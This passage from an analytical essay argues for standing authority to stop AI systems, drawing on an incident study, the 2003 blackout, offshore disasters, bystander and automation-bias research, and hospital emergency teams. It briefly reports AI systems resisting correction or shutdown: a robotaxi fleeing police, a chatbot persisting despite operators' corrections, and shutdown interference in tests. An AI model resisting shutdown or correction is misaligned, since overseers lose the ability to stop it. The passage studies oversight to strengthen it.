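The first three rows seem to strongly support new legal powers, but mostly powers over other people's systems. Perez's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, yet the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other institution stepped in. A judge could always have ignored the score, but no institution had been set up to review the program and suspend it everywhere. Someone in the grid engineer's position has a different problem, because she wants to stop her own employer's system.

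The result also depends heavily on cases of deepfakes and other harmful content that spreads through platforms. Perez coded these cases as missing authority because victims mainly lacked someone legally required to act and a remedy that works across borders. He also recorded that nobody can yet reliably screen such content in advance, and he acknowledges that a reader who gave that more weight would move many of these cases into the technology column.

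The physical row also needs careful reading, because in 18 of the 51 incidents where technology was missing, the system was a chatbot, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice. Vehicles account for another 15 incidents and robots for nine. These cases show how hard it is to build a system that recognises danger in time, on the road or in a conversation.

The more autonomous a system was, the more often operators or authorities stopped it. The share of incidents with a stop was 18 percent for ordinary tools, 23 percent for systems that assist a human decision, and 32 percent for agents. This may be because people are more cautious about autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous, and the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents, and the two models agreed less on how autonomous a system was than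 on what had stopped it.

Perez found just two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests.

### How far to trust the count

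The coding is least reliable on the questions that matter most to the legal argument. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. The scale tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. There is no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology.

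Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake. He had fixed the questions before the coding began, but he chose the rules for resolving disagreements after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents. He registered those rules before applying them to the whole set, and says that the main results hold when he counts only the incidents on which both models agreed.

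A larger uncertainty is that the database depends on public reports, which seldom include cases where an engineer quietly suspends an agent before it does damage. The true share of dangerous systems that someone stops could therefore be much higher than 20 percent. That figure covers harms that became public, half of them from about 2024 or later and many involving deepfakes or misinformation.

In the remaining 340 incidents without a stop, Perez found that someone could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power, but nobody did. In some cases it is hard to tell whether the means to stop a system was missing or just unused, but even a much smaller number would mean that many harmful systems kept running although someone was able and entitled to stop them.

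## Why people hesitate to stop a system

People hold back from stopping a system because they fear blame, doubt the evidence, defer to someone more senior or want to keep production going. They may also be unsure whether they are allowed to act. Supporters of standing authority would expect this to be true of many of the people who left a switch or a legal power unused in Perez's 340 incidents. If so, a written grant of authority would shorten the delay, but it could leave all the other causes in place.

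Few inquiries into AI incidents record what the people involved were thinking. Older industrial disasters are better documented, because official investigators questioned the people who could have stopped the process and listened to recordings of their calls.

### The control room in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates of the cost in the United States from $4 billion to $10 billion. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an electricity company whose operators ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

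When a transmission line fails, the power it carried shifts to the remaining lines. They heat up and sag, and if one touches a tree it fails too. Operators can stop the failures from spreading by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the other lines carry less power. FirstEnergy's operators had almost two hours between the first sign of trouble and when no human could have stopped the spread.

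| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The control room's alarm system fails | They do not realise that it has failed |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, calls about a line that has briefly disconnected | They have seen nothing at their end |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails | They do not notice |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the earlier fault | An operator replies that with no alarms, he sees no problem |
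| 15:32 | The second major line fails | They see voltages fall but suspect a fault elsewhere |
| 15:35–15:46 | A nuclear plant calls three times, finally to warn that it is close to shutting down | They begin to think something is wrong |
| 15:41 | The third major line fails | They learn of it from AEP at 15:45 |
| About 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system | Nobody declares an emergency |
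| 15:56 | PJM, which coordinates a neighbouring part of the grid, warns of an overload on a fourth line | They cannot confirm it and think AEP has lost equipment |
| 16:05:57 | The fourth line fails | The blackout spreads beyond control |

The investigators calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. Cutting off up to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have been enough to save the fourth line.

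The operators did not need anyone's permission. The industry's rules both authorized and required them to relieve an overload, and control-room staff had wide discretion over when to declare an emergency. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists their failure to use this authority among the company's faults. The duty to act was voluntary in the sense that nobody could fine a company for breaking the rules, but the operators' right to act was clear.

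The operators did not shed load mainly because they did not know they had to. For an hour and a half, they took the alarms' silence as evidence that nothing was wrong and discounted the people who told them otherwise. They had no large wall map showing the state of the lines. One operator worked across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and they rarely told each other what callers had said. They had never practised for a major emergency in a simulator.

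Hesitation could have mattered in the twenty minutes or so that remained after the supervisor's warning, but the operators still did not know how much of their system they had lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and its operators could cut off only a few groups of customers from the control room. They would have had to send staff out to throw switches for the rest, so even a decisive operator might have struggled to shed enough load in time.

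Unclear authority did play a part at another organisation, MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest and was supposed to watch over FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement, so MISO lacked the authority over it that the industry's rules called for. The investigators concluded that MISO should have issued directions anyway. That seems a little harsh, since MISO's monitoring tools were using outdated information and it had only a limited view of FirstEnergy's lines. Even with a signed agreement, MISO would not have known which order to give.

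The eighth of the report's 46 recommendations was to protect companies and individual operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also called on legislators and regulators to affirm publicly that shedding load in this way does not mean the operator has failed. Without such assurances, the report said, people "may hesitate". This is plausible, but the account of the afternoon contains no sign that anyone at FirstEnergy thought about a lawsuit. The recommendation would help an operator who understands the danger but is afraid to act, whereas FirstEnergy's operators understood the danger too late. The recommendations on training, monitoring tools, automatic load shedding and clearer emergency roles deal more directly with what went wrong.

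### Piper Alpha's neighbours

On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, which went on producing oil although their managers soon knew that something was wrong. The disaster killed 167 men (Hansard, 1990). They were 165 of the 226 people aboard and two rescuers, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

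In *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), Lord Cullen concluded that the Claymore and Tartan platforms should have shut down sooner. He found their managers ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. Each manager could have stopped his own platform's production, and British law already made him responsible for safety on it. Popular accounts often say that Claymore's manager kept pumping because the company's onshore office had not given permission. If he did wait for permission, it was probably more out of deference to his superiors than for lack of authority.

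The evidence was also incomplete. The first explosion disabled Piper's control room and cut its communications, so the managers could not ask its crew how bad the fire was or whether oil from their own platforms was making it worse. The cost of stopping was obvious, because a platform that shuts down loses production and takes time to restart. These causes are hard to separate so long afterwards, but each gives a manager a reason to wait, and asking the office lets him put off the decision.

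Stopping production on the neighbouring platforms earlier might not have saved the burning platform. The Chemical Engineer describes oil and gas lines rupturing one after another and feeding flames about 200 metres high. An earlier stop would have reduced the flow of oil towards the fire, but it could not have quickly emptied gas pipelines that were already full.

### Who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

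Of these disasters, the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, which killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010, most clearly shows confusion over authority. The rig had an emergency disconnect system, designed to seal the well and release the rig from it, but two people were in charge and it was unclear which of them should decide to use it.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation* (2011) explains how this came about. The Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had classified it in a way that allowed divided command, apparently through a clerical error. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. Command should have passed to the captain immediately after the explosions, but it did not, and the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect. The Coast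 Guard concluded that the confusion may have affected the decision to use the system.

A better rule could have removed this confusion by naming one person and stating when command passed to that person. It would probably have saved only a short time, because the crew activated the system about seven minutes after the first explosion. By then the system no longer worked, probably because the explosions had damaged the cables that carried the signal. The panel on the bridge indicated that the disconnection had begun, but the rig stayed attached to the well.

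The crew had a better opportunity to stop earlier that evening, when they tested whether the well was sealed. They released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, and each time it built up again, which suggested that oil or gas was entering the well. They accepted a mistaken explanation for the pressure, ran the test another way and decided that the well had passed. Nobody needed more authority to stop at that point. According to the presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), many of the companies' decisions that increased the risk also saved time and money. This does not prove that anyone consciously put the schedule first, but people accept a reassuring explanation more easily when the alternative is an expensive delay.

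### A button anyone may press

None of these cases isolates the effect of authority, because the people involved also faced technical uncertainty and commercial pressure. The fatal escalator accident at Davis station, near Boston, comes closer. The riders had no production to protect and no superior to consult, and the stop button was marked.

Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. According to press reports that Perez cites, two of the riders who passed him on the adjacent staircase pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The two riders had evidently seen that he was in trouble and were willing to touch a stranger, but they either did not think of the stop button or did not want to press it.

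After his death, the MBTA, which runs the station, started a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the MBTA as saying that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency". On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman suffered only a hand injury. According to Perez, about two minutes passed before the escalator stopped. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA praised the rider who pressed the button.

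Riders had the same right to press the button in July as in February. The campaign may have made the difference by reminding them that the button existed and was meant for them. But one rescue is weak evidence, and the second rider was standing close by when the accident happened. News of the first death had probably also made people more alert.

Organisations sometimes deliberately avoid publicising the authority to stop a system. Washington's transit agency once kept quiet about the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The rule is a sensible one against pranks, but a nervous passenger might read it as a warning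 against using the system at all. A company could make the same mistakes if its engineers had never read the policy that authorises them to stop an AI system, or if that policy was full of threats about misuse.

### What bystander experiments found

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are less likely to act when others could act instead. Each student sat alone in a room and talked with other students over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, then described and acted out a seizure. The researchers varied only how many other people the participant believed were listening.

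| Whom the participant believed was listening | Participants | Share who sought help before the voice was cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 13 | 85% |
| One other person | 26 | 62% |
| Four other people | 13 | 31% |

Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because someone else may. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The victim's chance of getting help also changed less than the table suggests. If five listeners each had a 31 percent chance of seeking help and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so was about 84 percent, almost the same as with a single listener. But the delay was longer, and real bystanders watch one another, so they do not decide independently.

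The same two researchers studied that influence in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). They let smoke seep into a room where a participant was filling in a questionnaire. Of 24 participants who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Only one participant in ten reported it when two other people in the room, who were secretly working for the researchers, ignored it. These participants appear to have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Operators in a control room might similarly each assume that somebody else would have spoken up about a real fault.

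Later research is more encouraging. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. It found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, but by less when the emergency was dangerous. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster, so they rely less on other people's reactions. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage by Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders at Davis station were therefore not typical of how people behave.

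The bystander effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies, but this may not help much with AI agents. Anyone can see that a fight is dangerous, while an odd switching command at two in the morning is ambiguous, like smoke coming through a vent. The electricity company's duty engineer, the developer's on-call officer and the cloud company's staff might each see part of the problem and expect one of the others to deal with it.

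Giving everyone the authority to stop a system helps when the person who sees the danger is alone, but Darley and Latané's result suggests that it can also leave everyone waiting for someone else. Naming the duty engineer makes her situation more like that of the single listener on the intercom. A company could let anyone stop the agent and also make one named person accountable for deciding whether to stop it.

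### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Someone who knows she has the authority to stop a system may still prefer to do nothing. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than equal or greater harm caused by inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Many participants refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease, to avoid causing any deaths themselves.

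*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined the results from 21 samples and found a moderate bias of a little under half a standard deviation. The plausible range ran from a small effect to a large one, so the bias probably depends a good deal on the situation. Most of these studies use imaginary dilemmas and participants with no training for them, so a grid operator who has rehearsed load shedding might think differently.

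Load shedding resembles the vaccine problem. An operator who sheds 1,500 megawatts certainly causes an outage, and the customers she cuts off can identify her. If she waits, a much larger outage may follow, but it may also never happen, and if it does, it will seem to have been caused by falling lines. Stopping an AI agent can feel the same to an engineer, because she would visibly be the cause of a delayed repair, while a blackout that happened because she let the agent run would appear to be the agent's fault. Whether it is reasonable for her to wait depends partly on how the law assigns liability for stopping the agent unnecessarily and for failing to stop it in time.

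A formal role may reduce the bias. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions*, found that participants treated harmful acts and harmful omissions more alike when the person had a responsibility towards the victim, as a ship's captain has towards a sailor. If that carries over to real decisions, naming the engineer in a rule would both permit her to act and lead her colleagues, and perhaps the engineer herself, to see a failure to stop the agent as a decision she is responsible for. It would also give her a new reason to fear blame, so a duty without protection could make her position worse.

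### Trusting the machine

FirstEnergy's operators trusted the silence of their alarm system over what people told them by telephone. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can make people miss a danger the system has not reported, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time. Students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, responded correctly 97 percent of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, most students followed it.

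Experts are less prone to automation bias than students, but they still show it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
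|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice, those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore increase overseers' trust in AI without improving their judgment.

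These studies measure whether people accept a machine's advice, which is slightly different from whether they will shut the machine down. But the engineer has to decide that the agent is wrong before she can decide to stop it. An agent that explains itself could make this harder than a silent alarm did, because it can give a plausible reason for each strange command. Her authority to stop it would be more useful if she had information that the agent does not produce, such as direct readings from the substations.

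### What a legal grant could remove

| Cause of delay | Where it appears | What a grant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority | MISO in 2003; the divided command on the Deepwater Horizon | Remove it, by naming one holder for each stop and the moment at which command passes |
| Fear of blame | The recommendation to shield operators; the omission-bias experiments | Reduce it, by barring lawsuits and discipline for a stop in good faith |
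| Doubt about the evidence | FirstEnergy's control room; the pressure test; the smoke experiment | Little, unless the rule makes unresolved doubt a reason to stop |
| Deference to rank | The captain's request for permission; probably Piper Alpha's neighbours | Reduce it, by letting the holder act without asking and forbidding others to countermand her |
| Production pressure | Possibly Piper Alpha's neighbours and the Deepwater Horizon | Little, unless the operator also has a workable fallback |

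Doubt about the evidence did the most damage in these cases, and it is one of the causes that granting authority alone affects least. It also seems to explain why OpenAI let its agents' test continue on 27 June 2026. Unclear authority therefore explains why some people wait, but it is a poor general explanation. The cases are biased, however. Inquiries follow disasters, so they seldom record an employee who saw a small problem, thought it was not her place to act, and was lucky that no disaster followed.

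Legal authority granted in advance can do more to reduce hesitation over rank and blame than hesitation over unclear evidence, provided it does not require a grid engineer to act "in consultation with management". Even then, no statute can prevent her colleagues from resenting a night of work caused by an unnecessary shutdown.

Aviation shows how much people can hesitate even when their authority is clear. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, the rules require the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away to try again. They have the authority and training to do so. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of these unstable approaches. Most of the others presumably end in a safe landing, which teaches pilots that continuing usually works. An engineer who has watched an AI agent recover from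 a dozen strange commands might learn the same lesson.

The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore. An electricity company could go further and have the switching interface close automatically a few minutes after a suspicious command, unless the engineer decided to keep it open. If a switching sequence was under way, the interface would stay open until the sequence reached a safe point. The engineer would have to act to let the agent continue, so her reluctance to act would make a stop more likely.

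## What standing authority has achieved in other fields

Part of the argument for standing authority is a prediction that people with written authority and protection will act. Lawmakers have long given such authority to pilots, ships' masters, nuclear operators and electricity companies. Hospitals, oil companies and financial firms have their own versions, and researchers tested one hospital scheme in a randomised trial.

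### How the law words the grant

In the United States, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and has "final authority" over it, under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any general flight rule as far as needed to deal with the emergency. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report only if it asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance must also tell the controller as soon as possible, because other aircraft may be in the way, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

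The remote pilot of a drone has almost the same power under eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*. This is a useful precedent for AI because American law here gives emergency authority to someone who is not aboard, faces no personal risk and depends on a radio link.

Under SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, neither a ship's owner, charterer or operating company nor anyone else may prevent or restrict a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment (chapter V, regulation 34-1). A similar rule for the electricity company would forbid a manager to overrule the duty engineer when she suspends the agent.

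The nuclear rule shows most clearly why someone might need written authority. An American nuclear plant operates under a licence and a set of technical specifications, detailed limits on how staff may run it. Until 1983, staff could not lawfully depart from either, even in an emergency. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, staff needed to isolate certain tanks to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the specifications prohibited isolating the tanks. In a later proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) reported that companies had been "understandably reluctant" to act against their licences, but it did not say how often this had delayed anyone.

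The resulting provision, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no lawful action that would protect the public adequately is "immediately apparent". The NRC uses the same test for newer reactors in eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*. The phrase "immediately apparent" helps the operator, because finding a better option months later does not show that it was apparent at the time.

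In 1982 the NRC also promised to take enforcement action only if the departure was unreasonable in all the circumstances. This protects a plant from its regulator but doesn't protect employees from their employer or from lawsuits. The plant would have to telephone the NRC before acting if there was time, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards.

The NRC considered requiring its own staff to agree to each departure. It rejected the idea because this would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, possibly to officials on site who were not qualified to judge. Instead, 10 CFR 50.54(y) requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had argued that ordinary reactor operators should not decide because their training did not cover why the specifications mattered.

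Even this choice of holder, which seemed clear, caused confusion. An industry template that the NRC's staff approved in 2004 had the highest-ranking official on site obtain a senior operator's approval, which some people in the industry questioned. NRC officials answered in a draft notice, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that those staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. This keeps the chain of command intact, but it could transfer the decision from someone who understands the reactor to someone who does not. The electricity company should avoid copying this rule, because the engineer would lose her authority as soon as her manager could be reached.

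Nuclear regulators also decide some matters case by case. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the agency can agree not to enforce a specification when a plant unexpectedly breaches it and strict compliance would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. Plant staff act without asking the NRC only when there is no time to ask.

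The North American electricity grid reliability standard TOP-001 requires each "transmission operator" to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Those who receive an instruction must obey unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. The transmission operator is a company, so control room staff have this authority only if their employer delegates it to them.

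After the 2003 blackout, Congress adopted one of the investigators' main recommendations in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards mandatory and allowed fines for breaking them. But the act did not include the general protection from lawsuits and retaliation that the investigators had recommended for people who deliberately cut off customers to save the grid. When Texans sued the state's grid operator, ERCOT, over the power cuts of February 2021, it claimed sovereign immunity, which generally shields government bodies from lawsuits. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that defence in 2023, but an ordinary electricity company could not count on it.

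| Holder | Trigger | Permitted action | Protection | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Depart from flight rules as far as necessary | Makes the departure lawful | To the controller promptly; to the FAA on request |
| Ship's master | Professional judgement that safety requires a decision | Take and carry out the decision | Bars owners and others from interfering | None in the regulation |
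| Nuclear senior operator, or someone more senior | Immediate danger to the public and no adequate lawful alternative apparent | Depart reasonably from the licence | Makes a reasonable departure lawful | To the NRC by telephone |
| Transmission company | Threat to the reliability of its area | Act directly or instruct others, including to cut off customers | No general shield in the 2005 act | To the authorities after large deliberate cuts |

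These grants let the holder do whatever the emergency requires, and none is specifically a power to stop a machine. A pilot cannot stop in mid-air, and a ship may be in more danger without its engines. The rules describe the emergency in general terms instead of listing events, so they can cover a danger that a fixed list of triggers would leave out, but this approach depends heavily on the holder's judgement.

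### Whether these grants changed what people did

It is hard to tell whether pilots, ships' masters and nuclear operators behave differently because of these rules, because they also receive long training and nobody has randomly withheld the authority from some of them. Pilots have clear authority to abandon a landing but, as the figures on unstable approaches show, seldom use it. Authority is also of little help when the holder misjudges the danger. In 2015, the master of the American cargo ship *El Faro* was free to choose a safer route, and his officers suggested one, but he kept sailing towards Hurricane Joaquin and all 33 people aboard died.

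Grid operators used such authority more successfully in one recent emergency. Early on 15 February 2021, freezing weather disabled power plants across Texas, and the grid came within five minutes of a total collapse. ERCOT's operators prevented it by ordering power companies to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by about 20,000 megawatts. The cuts left millions of people without heating for hours or days, and many died, but a total blackout could have lasted for weeks.

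ERCOT's operators cut demand, which FirstEnergy's had failed to do in 2003. They could see the grid's frequency falling on their screens, and they had a plan for making the cuts. In September 2011, operators in southern California and Arizona worked under the same mandatory standards, but a failed line still led to a blackout of some 2.7 million customers in about eleven minutes. Investigators blamed poor planning and the operators' limited view of neighbouring grids. Authority seems to have been useful in Texas because the operators also had information and a rehearsed response.

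### A trial in 23 hospitals

The best evidence comes from Australian hospitals. Patients on ordinary wards often deteriorate for hours before their hearts stop, and nurses traditionally report this to the ward doctor. In hospitals with a medical emergency team, anyone on the ward may directly summon a group of intensive-care or emergency staff. This lets nurses bring in other doctors without permission, though it doesn't give them the right to override a doctor's treatment.

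Ken Hillman and colleagues published the MERIT trial of medical emergency teams in *The Lancet* in 2005. According to Chrysochoou and Gunn's *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (2006), the researchers collected data in 23 hospitals for two months, then randomly assigned 12 to introduce a team and 11 to continue as before. Staff in the first group had four months of lectures, videos and reminders. The researchers then compared the two groups over six months.

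The criteria for calling were simple and included a pulse below 40 or above 140 beats a minute, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 breaths a minute, and a sharp fall in consciousness. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the numerical criteria. The hospitals publicised the criteria on posters and attached them to every identity badge.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without a new team | Hospitals with a new team |
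|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths combined | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, so the new arrangement changed what staff did. The combined rate of harm was about 9 percent lower in the hospitals with a team, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). None of the three separate outcomes showed a statistically significant difference either.

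Staff also failed to call the team in most of the cases where they should have. The team visited only 30 percent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The comparable figure was 9 percent in the other hospitals, which had only their existing cardiac arrest teams. Some patients met the criteria less than 15 minutes before the emergency, so not every missed call meant a long delay.

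The trial could have missed a real benefit from the teams. It was designed to detect a 30 percent fall in harm, but the harms were rarer and hospitals varied more than expected. Chrysochoou and Gunn report the researchers' estimate that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Harm also fell in both groups during the study, perhaps because staff in the comparison hospitals had read about the idea or already used their arrest teams in a similar way.

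Some of the trial's investigators later asked whether the teams helped most where harm had been common. Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, found that for every 10 extra events per 1,000 admissions at the start, a hospital with a team saw an additional fall of about 6. One hospital with a team went from 15.4 events per 1,000 admissions to 5.9, and another from 19.8 to 12.4. A comparison hospital that started at 14.4 did not improve.

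This evidence is encouraging but weak. The starting figures covered only two months, so a hospital with an unlucky start would probably have improved anyway. The comparison hospitals showed a similar pattern for cardiac arrests. When the researchers simply divided the hospitals into those with high and low starting figures, they found no significant benefit from the teams in the high group.

Results look better over longer periods. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) linked the teams to fewer deaths across hospitals in the Melbourne area after two years. The study used past records, so other improvements in care may explain part of the result. Recent reviews combining many studies also suggest fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. If an electricity company gave its engineers authority to override or shut down AI agents and saw no benefit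 in six months, it would be too early to abandon the policy.

### Why nurses do not call

Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff recognise that a patient is deteriorating and ask for help. In the nine studies that measured late or missing calls, these affected between 21 and 57 percent of the patients who had met the criteria for a call.

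Deference to doctors was a more common reason than fear. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76 percent said they would alert the responsible doctor before calling the team, while 15 percent mentioned fear of criticism. Italian researchers found that 62 percent of nurses regarded the covering doctor as the main barrier. The written rule allowed nurses to call the team directly, but they were still in the habit of asking a doctor first. This suggests that promising not to punish the grid engineer would solve only the smaller part of her problem. Her company would also have to make it normal to suspend the agent before calling a manager.

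Hierarchy cannot fully explain the delays, because in one of the studies doctors delayed more often than nurses (29 percent of cases against 18 percent). In another, the staff's belief that they had the situation under control accounted for about half the missed calls. Experts may wait because they expect to solve the problem themselves. A developer's engineers, who know how to repair a model, might therefore be slower to shut it down than a customer who can only turn it off.

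Better monitoring did not guarantee more calls either. Difonzo describes a study in which wards with automated monitors recorded vital signs far more completely, yet staff made no call for 81 percent of the patients who needed one, against 53 percent on ordinary wards. The difference may arise simply because automated monitors pick up warning signs that other wards never record, but recording those signs evidently did not lead staff to act on them.

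Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don’t Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at an Ontario hospital and concluded that nurses make the decision to call more complicated than it needs to be. Their review of earlier research found that nurses look for further justification when the signs are subtle and worry about how the team will react. Some doctors take a call as a sign that they cannot manage their own patient. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a synthesis of interview studies, quotes a clinician who could see a patient deteriorating and found it "amazing" that colleagues thought the patient "not sick enough" for the team. It also lists staff shortages and a lack of training after the scheme's launch as reasons.

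A false alarm on a ward wastes some time, but shutting down a business system can cost far more. If nurses hesitate to raise an alarm about a patient in front of them, an engineer will probably hesitate longer over a shutdown. That is another reason to let the engineer start with a narrow measure.

Hospitals have had some success in getting staff to call medical emergency teams more often and sooner. The Austin Hospital in Melbourne told its staff that nobody could be criticised for calling and that the team would not take over the patient. Calls grew from 25 a month in 2000 to more than 100 a month at the end of 2005. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients at a single hospital, over five times the rate in MERIT, and suggests that preparing for twelve months instead of four may explain the difference. The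 comparison exaggerates that difference, because the paper studied surgical patients, who are more likely to need the team than the average patient. At one hospital in Difonzo's review, the share of late calls fell from 40 to 22 percent over five years.

### Authority to stop work

Oil and construction companies commonly let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous. The evidence on how well this works is much weaker than the hospital evidence, because it mostly comes from surveys and interviews. Companies can count the stops workers make, but it is harder to count the times a worker saw a danger and kept quiet.

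The Deepwater Horizon had a stop-work policy before it exploded. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, which the presidential commission later described, 46 percent said they thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey asked about colleagues' fear of reporting, so it does not show that anyone had been punished for stopping work. But workers who fear reprisals for reporting a problem probably also fear them for stopping the drill. A federal rule now forbids reprisals offshore, although a manager can still retaliate in ways that are hard to prove, such as assigning worse shifts or denying a promotion.

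Production pressure remains even where nobody retaliates. Weber and colleagues called their 2018 study of the subject *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. Toyota reduced this pressure on its assembly lines by making stops less disruptive. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which summons a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops at the end of the work step only if they have not solved the problem by then, so the worker does not have to decide alone whether a fault is serious enough to stop the line.

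A version for the grid agent would hold its next command when the engineer raised a concern, giving her and the developer a few minutes to look at it. This works better for a suspicious maintenance schedule than for an agent already sending commands to the wrong substations.

### Trading software at Knight Capital

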